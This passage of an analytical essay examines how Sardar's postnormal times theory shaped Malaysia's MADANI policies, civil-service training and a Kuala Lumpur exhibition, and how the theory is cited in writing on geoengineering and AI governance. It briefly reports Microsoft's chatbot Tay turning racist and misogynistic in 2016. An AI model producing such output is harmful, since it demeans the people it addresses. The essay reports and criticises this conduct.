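In July 2023 Anwar announced an economic programme, *Ekonomi MADANI*, with seven targets for the next ten years. Two of them, a larger share of national income for workers and a better position in the Corruption Perceptions Index, fit SCRIPT's concern with inequality and trust. The first target, to make Malaysia one of the world's 30 largest economies, seems harder to reconcile with SCRIPT, in which Anwar compared prosperity to a tree that reaches its natural size and then sustains everything around it.

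The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is a more demanding test, because these plans guide development spending. James Chai examined it in *Madani Economics* (2026), published by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. He calls the plan the first official document to put the Madani economic vision into practice, but concludes that its three main aims (economic growth, social protection and better governance) have "no direct connection" to Madani's founding texts, principles or prescribed policies. Chai also reports that civil servants were heavily involved in the plan and had little direct outside help, which may partly explain this.

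In the summary of the *Thirteenth Malaysia Plan* (2025), the Ministry of Economy sets ten macroeconomic targets, including export growth of 5.8% a year. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had called this kind of planning insufficient in his book *SCRIPT*. In his foreword to the plan, dated 31 July 2025, he mentions "increasingly complex and pressing challenges" but not postnormal times.

Ten weeks later, Anwar, who is also finance minister, used the phrase again. He began his preface to the Ministry of Finance's *The Economy 2026* with "We live in post-normal times" and wrote that upheavals now strike all at once. The preface then turns to growth, unemployment and the ringgit. He seems to use the term to describe a difficult world, but does not need it to make economic policy.

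| Text | Postnormal theory | Policy questions | Six values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIPT, 2022 | Argued at length | Complete | Presented as Malaysian |
| MADANI framework in Malay, 2023 | Stated briefly | Nearly complete | Drawn from the Qur'an |
| Budget information box, 2023 | One phrase and the diagram | General advice to monitor and review | Headings for measures |
| Anwar's preface, October 2025 | The phrase and the idea of simultaneity | None | Not listed |

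### A course for civil servants

The theory has had a clearer effect on training. INTAN, the national institute that trains civil servants, offered a course called "Post-Normal Leadership" in 2024 and 2026. The course synopsis opens with a quotation from Sardar, "Post-normal times cannot be managed but only navigated", then describes the three Cs. According to INTAN's brochure, participants learn about trends in leadership, how leaders think in the postnormal era and what challenges they face.

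The government has also taught the idea in shorter sessions. MPC's *Seminar Kenegaraan Malaysia MADANI Penjawat Awam Persekutuan Negeri Sabah* describes a seminar for 160 federal civil servants in Sabah that included a talk called "Malaysia MADANI: Era Pasca Normal". The speaker worked in a strategic communications unit, so the talk may have been meant as much to explain the government's message as to change how officials work.

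The INTAN course is the only procedure that clearly comes from the theory. Its return in 2026 suggests that the institute found it worth repeating, but officials can learn the three Cs without using them. No example was found of a ministry changing a bill or budget item because of SCRIPT's questions.

### The exhibition

The fullest public presentation of the theory in Malaysia was an exhibition that opened on 26 May 2024 on the top floor of Berjaya Times Square, a shopping mall in Kuala Lumpur. Sardar and Scott Jordan curated it. The CPPFS had reworked an earlier exhibition, "Welcome to Postnormal Times", which Anwar opened in October 2023, to include MADANI. Bernama (2024), the state news agency, called the 2024 version a collaboration between the prime minister and the CPPFS, with the mall as sponsor and organiser.

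Six local artists contributed works on the six values, including a sculpture based on the bamboo equipment of gold miners in Pahang. Topics of other displays included climate change, gene editing and AI. Anwar spent about an hour there and, according to The Star's *Ministries urged to make periodic visits to Post-Normal Era Madani Exhibition* (2024), asked every ministry to schedule regular visits.

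Sardar explained how the theory and the values fit together in The Star's *Madani values can act as compass to navigate uncertainties of post-normal world* (2024). He said that people surrounded by the three Cs can find their way only by their own values, and that MADANI is a vision of a better Malaysia based on six values. On this view, a government that kept the values and dropped the questions would still have kept the practical part of the theory. But almost any government could choose trust, prosperity and sustainability without having heard of postnormal times, so the values alone are weak evidence of Sardar's influence.

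The Diplomat's *Anwar Ibrahim's 'Postnormal Times MADANI Exhibition' Aims to Change Malaysia's Conversation* described the exhibition as "genuinely excellent", bolder than anything in the National Museum, and frank about the lack of easy answers. The exhibition team, which is not a neutral source, reported that thousands of schoolchildren and most visiting civil servants had responded well.

Some visitors from the religious bureaucracy were uneasy about the exhibition, but one minister wanted a light sculpture from it in every mosque. The reviewer's main reservations were its out-of-the-way location and its neglect of history. The opposition Islamic party, PAS, was using painful episodes such as the 1969 race riots very effectively on social media, and nothing in the exhibition countered this.

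### Slogan or policy?

The CPPFS says on its website that SCRIPT/MADANI "is now the national policy" of Anwar's administration, which is correct as a description of the government's official framework. Sardar and Jordan have also presented it to the APF, a professional association of futurists, as a national platform for "futures literate policy". That claim requires evidence that the framework changes decisions, and the budget and the five-year plan suggest that it does not.

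Malaysian critics have mostly asked the broader question of whether MADANI has led to any reform. The Diplomat's reviewer thought it reasonable for groups such as Bersih, which campaigns for clean elections, to worry that MADANI would remain an empty slogan. S. Munirah Alatas, a retired academic, made a similar criticism in Melbourne Asia Review's *The Contradictions in Anwar's Civilising Mission in Malaysia*, objecting that Anwar had kept ministers tainted by corruption and neglected education. Malaysia needed about 50,000 new engineers in five years, by one estimate, while its universities were producing about 5,000 a year. Anwar had postponed higher education reform until 2026.

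Alatas was not writing about postnormal theory, but education is where the theory might have been expected to matter most. Sardar had advised Anwar on education, and in the book SCRIPT, Anwar had called for university "departments without walls" and for schools that teach critical thinking and futures literacy.

Anwar returned to the theory in *Rethinking Ourselves: Justice, Reform and Ignorance in Postnormal Times* (2025). According to New Mandala's *Book review*, he argues that Islamic ethics can support a tolerant democracy, drawing on thinkers from Ibn Khaldun to John Rawls and on his own years in prison. He presents postnormal times as the reason people must rethink both their consciences and their institutions. The idea has a larger role in the book than in his budget preface, but it does not serve as a policy procedure, as it does in SCRIPT.

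The reviewer found the book stimulating but hard to reconcile with Anwar's record. His government depends on UMNO, a party he had long condemned for corruption, and in 2025 the authorities dropped or downgraded cases against senior UMNO figures. The reviewer also pointed to arrests of Shia Muslims and pressure on other religious minorities. These failures make it harder for the CPPFS to use Malaysia to demonstrate what postnormal theory can achieve, though they don't show that the theory is wrong.

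In August 2026, the Ministry of Finance's pre-budget statement, *Kenyataan Prabelanjawan 2027* (2026), still called the government the MADANI administration. Anwar's own position is less secure. Malaysiakini's *Cards on the table* (2026), published on the fourth anniversary of his premiership, put his approval rating at around 50% and noted that his coalition had been on the losing side in four state elections in a row. Leslie Lopez (2026), in *After 3 successive state election setbacks, can PM Anwar turn the tide*, wrote on 4 December that the next general election was at most 15 months away.

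A new prime minister would have little reason to keep Anwar's slogan. One visitor to the exhibition asked why anyone should pay attention to Anwar's latest pet topics when another government would have other priorities. The INTAN course might survive a change of government more easily, since it could continue under another title.

### Singapore, UNESCO and the intelligence services

Singapore's civil service also uses animals to talk about the future, but not because of Sardar. In October 2017 its magazine, *Challenge*, published *Future Beasts And Where to Find Them*, a guide to the "menagerie" of foresight. The guide includes the black swan and the black elephant, along with a dirty white swan, a red swan and a boiling frog. It uses a description of the black elephant by Peter Ho, a senior adviser to Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. It does not mention Sardar or the black jellyfish,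 which he and Sweeney introduced.

The word "menagerie" is weak evidence of borrowing from Sardar and Sweeney, who had used it the year before, because it is an obvious name for a collection of animals. The guide also uses mad cow disease differently from Sardar, who gave it as an example of a decision under uncertainty. It lists the expected deaths as a red swan, a probable disaster that never happened.

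Postnormal times may have reached international organisations through Sweeney, who has held a UNESCO chair in Tashkent and worked with other international bodies. UNESCO chairs are university posts, however, and holding one does not make the holder's theories UNESCO policy. A UNESCO report or workshop guide that used the Three Tomorrows would be much better evidence of adoption.

Serra del Pino and Sardar addressed governments directly in a 2017 article on intelligence services. The article is a proposal, so it shows where they hoped the theory would be useful. Only a change in how a service works could show that anyone had accepted the proposal.

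## Use in writing on AI and emerging technology

Technology appears throughout postnormal theory, usually as an example of complexity or chaos. Only a few texts examine a technology closely enough for later writers on AI to build on, and Sardar and Sweeney wrote most of them.

### Sardar on big data, AI and wisdom

Sardar's *The smog of ignorance* (2020) began as a lecture in Kuala Lumpur. It starts from management consultant Russell Ackoff's 1989 scheme, in which people refine data into information, information into knowledge, and knowledge into wisdom. Sardar thinks big data breaks this sequence, because companies gather lies, conspiracy theories and prejudice along with facts, and computers turn them all into correlations that pass for knowledge. The result mixes true knowledge, such as tested science, with "toxic" knowledge, such as how to build autonomous weapons, and all of it carries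 the three kinds of ignorance (plain, vincible and invincible). He expects AI to increasingly shape this mixture and repeat its biases, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 when it became racist and misogynistic within hours of release. AI may help people find new treatments or even make better decisions, but Sardar denies that it can be wise, because wisdom involves virtues such as compassion and humility, and only people can take responsibility for a decision. He therefore wants communities to exercise wisdom together, which includes knowing when to stay still.

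The point about responsibility is the strongest and has the clearest use in governance, since it suggests that any organisation using AI should name a person who answers for what the system decides. But Sardar takes it from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and it would hold just as well in normal times. His argument about wisdom is weaker. He notes that psychologists who study wisdom rely on people to say who is wise, and concludes that wisdom is "essentially a human attribute". But people can also judge abilities that aren't essentially human, such as a dog's herding at a sheepdog trial.

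Some of the details have also aged badly. Sardar lists speaking Urdu among the tacit skills that AI could never acquire, because people learn them only by joining a community, but AI systems now hold conversations in Urdu. He also quotes, without objection, a 2013 claim that Google could track flu from search terms about as well as official data did. Google had stopped publishing those estimates in 2015, after badly overestimating the 2012–13 flu season, so he missed a good example of big data producing false confidence.

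Sardar's position on knowledge is unsettled. In 2020 he said that a core of objective knowledge would survive, because scientists would still test hypotheses and honest journalists would still check facts. Two years later, in *Emerging Epistemologies*, he said that age-old notions of knowledge "have ceased to be meaningful". The difference matters for AI because an auditor can check a system's answers against reliable knowledge, but it is hard to see what an audit would consist of if there were none.

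### Sweeney on geoengineering and the web

Sweeney has written most about technologies whose effects nobody can know in advance. One is geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. In July 2012 a businessman called Russ George had 100 tons of iron sulphate dumped off the coast of Canada to feed a bloom of plankton, which he hoped would absorb carbon dioxide and store it deep in the Pacific. A large bloom reportedly followed. Some people were delighted, but many others denounced him for acting alone.

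In 2014 Sweeney used this case to build scenarios. He combined a two-by-two matrix of two uncertainties, command and control, with the Mānoa School method from Hawaii, which uses four standard kinds of future (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation). He expected command and control to affect how people design, develop and spread climate technologies, so he built the question of who governs into the scenarios from the start. This is a sensible approach to a technology that one determined person can try before any government agrees to it.

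Sweeney places this work in an age of "global weirding", a term he prefers to "global warming". In HuffPost's *On Jellyfish and Listening to the Futures*, he calls "warming" a diagnosis and "weirding" a prognosis, meaning that systems people rely on, such as the water cycle, will change in strange ways. He thinks the remedies are becoming strange too. In an essay in Sardar's *The Postnormal Times Reader*, he describes a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Matthew Liao and colleagues to explore voluntary biomedical changes to people, including an intolerance to red meat and shorter bodies, to limit climate change. He comments, "Extreme leading to more extreme!" If he is right, governments may approve technologies in an emergency that they would have rejected a decade earlier, which is a good reason to agree on rules before one happens.

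Sweeney's own answer is to involve more people. In his doctoral dissertation, *Playing with Geoengineered Futures* (2018), he argues that there are better ways than existing ones to get people thinking about radical possibilities, and presents GeoFutr, a game platform on which players can invent and contest geoengineered futures. A game could well reveal who would object to dumping iron in the ocean, and why, before anyone tries it. It can't establish how much carbon the plankton would bury, and someone would still have to decide whether to allow the dumping. Sweeney's later article, *Not Organic Gardening or Rocket Science*, examines the metaphors people use for geoengineering.

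Sweeney's essay "Infectious Connectivity" (2015), also in the *Reader*, asks whether the web could spread mass psychogenic illness, once known as mass hysteria, much more widely. His example is an outbreak in Le Roy, New York, where teenagers at a high school began to have tics, spasms and seizures in 2011. About 20 people were eventually affected, and the state health department diagnosed mass psychogenic illness. One patient was a 36-year-old nurse who had had no direct contact with the students but had followed the outbreak on social media. The case is a reason to ask the question, but it is weak evidence for any answer because, as Sweeney admits, the diagnosis is subjective and disputed.

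Sweeney then works through the Three Tomorrows. His black elephant, the danger people ignore, is small children's use of screens. In one survey, 86% of 2,403 parents said they had used a smartphone to calm or occupy an upset child. At the time, paediatricians discouraged screens for children under two, and nobody had done long-term studies of phones and tablets. The black swan is a group that turns social media into a neurological weapon. The black jellyfish is electromagnetic hypersensitivity, in which people report headaches and fatigue from phones and similar devices. In blinded tests their symptoms do not match their exposure, and the best predictor is whether they believe a nearby device is switched on. Sweeney asks what would happen if 10%, 20% or 30% of the world's population had these symptoms.

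The three scenarios form one continuous story. In the first, thousands of children in 27 countries fall ill, and all they have in common is a popular language-learning app. Scientists had raised concerns, but parents thrilled with their children's progress drowned them out. Leaked documents later show that a government had funded the underlying research and lost the technology in a cyberattack. Finally, an extremist group announces an invisible weapon, and thousands of people flee to rural camps that ban electronics, though doctors find them healthy.

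The last scenario poses a problem for regulators that Sweeney does not spell out. An inspector who tested the phones would find nothing wrong with them, because the illness comes from fear. Safety limits would not help much, and a public warning might make things worse. Sweeney deliberately stops at questions, which he thinks are "far more important than answers", and complains that futurists are too eager to produce strategies. But an official deciding whether to approve the language app would have several new concerns and no way to rank them.

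### Where colleagues place AI

In his 2021 guide to building scenarios, Serra del Pino puts artificial intelligence among the familiar futures. People already have a picture of it from films such as *Blade Runner* and *Her*, but he thinks the picture is partial, uncritical and usually disempowering. He places "genuine" AI, meaning self-conscious AI, under deep uncertainty, along with the collapse of the European Union and a new mass extinction.

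Consciousness is an odd basis for this distinction. A system could put millions of people out of work, or help someone build a weapon, without being aware of anything. Researchers could also answer many questions about such a system while having no idea whether it was conscious. A planner who reserved the deepest doubts for self-conscious machines might ask too few questions about the unconscious ones already in use.

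Colleagues soon began to treat AI as part of the present. The 2024 exhibition in Kuala Lumpur listed "the AI revolution" among today's major issues, according to Critical Muslim, a magazine that Sardar edits. *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2*, from the same year, cites the move to generative AI, "and even machine superintelligence", as evidence that postnormal times have arrived. On this account, AI went from a familiar future to part of the present in about three years, which is another reason not to rely on the scheme's time spans.

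Mayo also includes AI and killer robots in a long list of current crises, but his argument about smartphones is more useful. He says each new model stretches people's idea of what is normal, until a powerful computer in every pocket seems like a necessity. Companies benefit because the sooner people get used to one product without examining its effects, the sooner they will buy the next. The same could easily happen with AI assistants. His argument suggests reviewing a product's effects before schools and clinics come to depend on it.

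The kinds of ignorance can also suggest what a regulator should do. Suppose a hospital is considering using AI to read scans. It doesn't know how often the system misses a tumour, but it could find out by running a trial. It also doesn't know whether its radiologists will lose their skill after ten years of relying on the system. It can only learn that over time, so it should keep testing them and make sure it can go back to the old arrangement. It may also be assuming that scans should take place in a hospital, and a trial wouldn't reveal that assumption.

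This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but medical regulators already require trials and monitor products after approval. The labels include no limit on missed tumours and no rule for who can order the hospital to stop. A hospital can also sort the risks wrongly, most seriously when it is sure that a trial has answered its question but the trial measured the wrong thing. So far, the labels mainly describe how hard it is to govern AI.

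### Citations in AI governance

Two web searches and one search of a preprint server, for work from 2024 to 2026, found no paper on AI governance that cites postnormal times and is clearly from outside Sardar's network. The searches were small, used no citation index, and did not cover AI laws or international frameworks, so outside uses may well exist. Citations of post-normal science, the earlier approach of Funtowicz and Ravetz, are not counted here because a writer who cites them on involving the public in decisions about AI has not necessarily drawn on Sardar.

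*When The Past Is Not Prelude*, by Jones and Weaver, is the only paper found that applies postnormal times to AI at length. It cites sources up to June 2025. It is not clearly independent, because Jones wrote two articles with Mayo and Serra del Pino in 2021. The paper is about the weakening of the international order built on sovereign states and the post-war economic institutions. Jones and Weaver see climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI, machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human abilities) as the two main forces behind further change.

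They analyse AGI under five postnormal headings. It is complex because it would affect jobs, military power and even the definition of a human being. It could become chaotic if a system improved itself faster than governments could respond. Open-source AI creates a contradiction because it spreads power more widely but also increases risk. Ignorance is severe, since nobody knows how to measure general intelligence or reliably align it with human values. The timing is uncertain, although in 2025 they thought AGI could plausibly emerge within three to five years.

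Most of this fairly summarizes widely shared concerns, but the section under the chaos heading is the weakest. Jones and Weaver expect rapid self-improvement to begin once AGI becomes conscious, but it would instead require skill at AI research. They also describe "hallucination" as a recursive generation of errors, but the word usually means that a model has confidently stated something false.

Their proposals go well beyond those of Sardar and Sweeney. They want governments to scan for early signs of change, run simulations, and test AI policies in "sandboxes" (small pilot projects with limited risk). They also argue that no technology should be adopted without an ethical assessment. Their framework, RIOTS, stands for resistant, interdependent, open, transformative, and situated. "Resistant" includes hard limits on monopolies and military use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.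 "Situated" means that ethics should start from local culture, so developers should train language models on culturally grounded values.

Jones and Weaver list AGI capability next to glacier loss as a slow-moving trend to monitor, but they also warn of an intelligence explosion. They reject universal ethics but want guardrails for the whole planet, and they do not explain who would set them when cultures disagree. They say there are "no serious efforts towards multilateral regulation" of AGI, although the Council of Europe had opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

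The paper takes its five headings from postnormal times, along with much of its case for "situated" ethics, which draws on Sardar's idea of "Mutually Assured Diversity". Most of its practical proposals, including sandboxes, simulations and whistleblower protection, do not depend on the theory, and Jones and Weaver themselves link public participation to post-normal science.

Complexity theory can support a similar diagnosis without Sardar's framework. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point to feedback loops from training AI on data generated by other AI, and to failures that could spread through critical infrastructure. They also use the term "deep uncertainty", which is easy to mistake for Sardar's but is a general term in policy research.

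*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats complexity as the core of AI governance. It asks regulators to expect people to adapt to a rule instead of assuming they will comply. For example, if a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers have a reason to stay just below the limit. It also asks regulators to build institutions that can learn over time. Kolt and colleagues add principles for when to regulate and what level of risk should trigger intervention. Jones and Weaver want early warning systems for AGI but do not say what readings should prompt a government to act.
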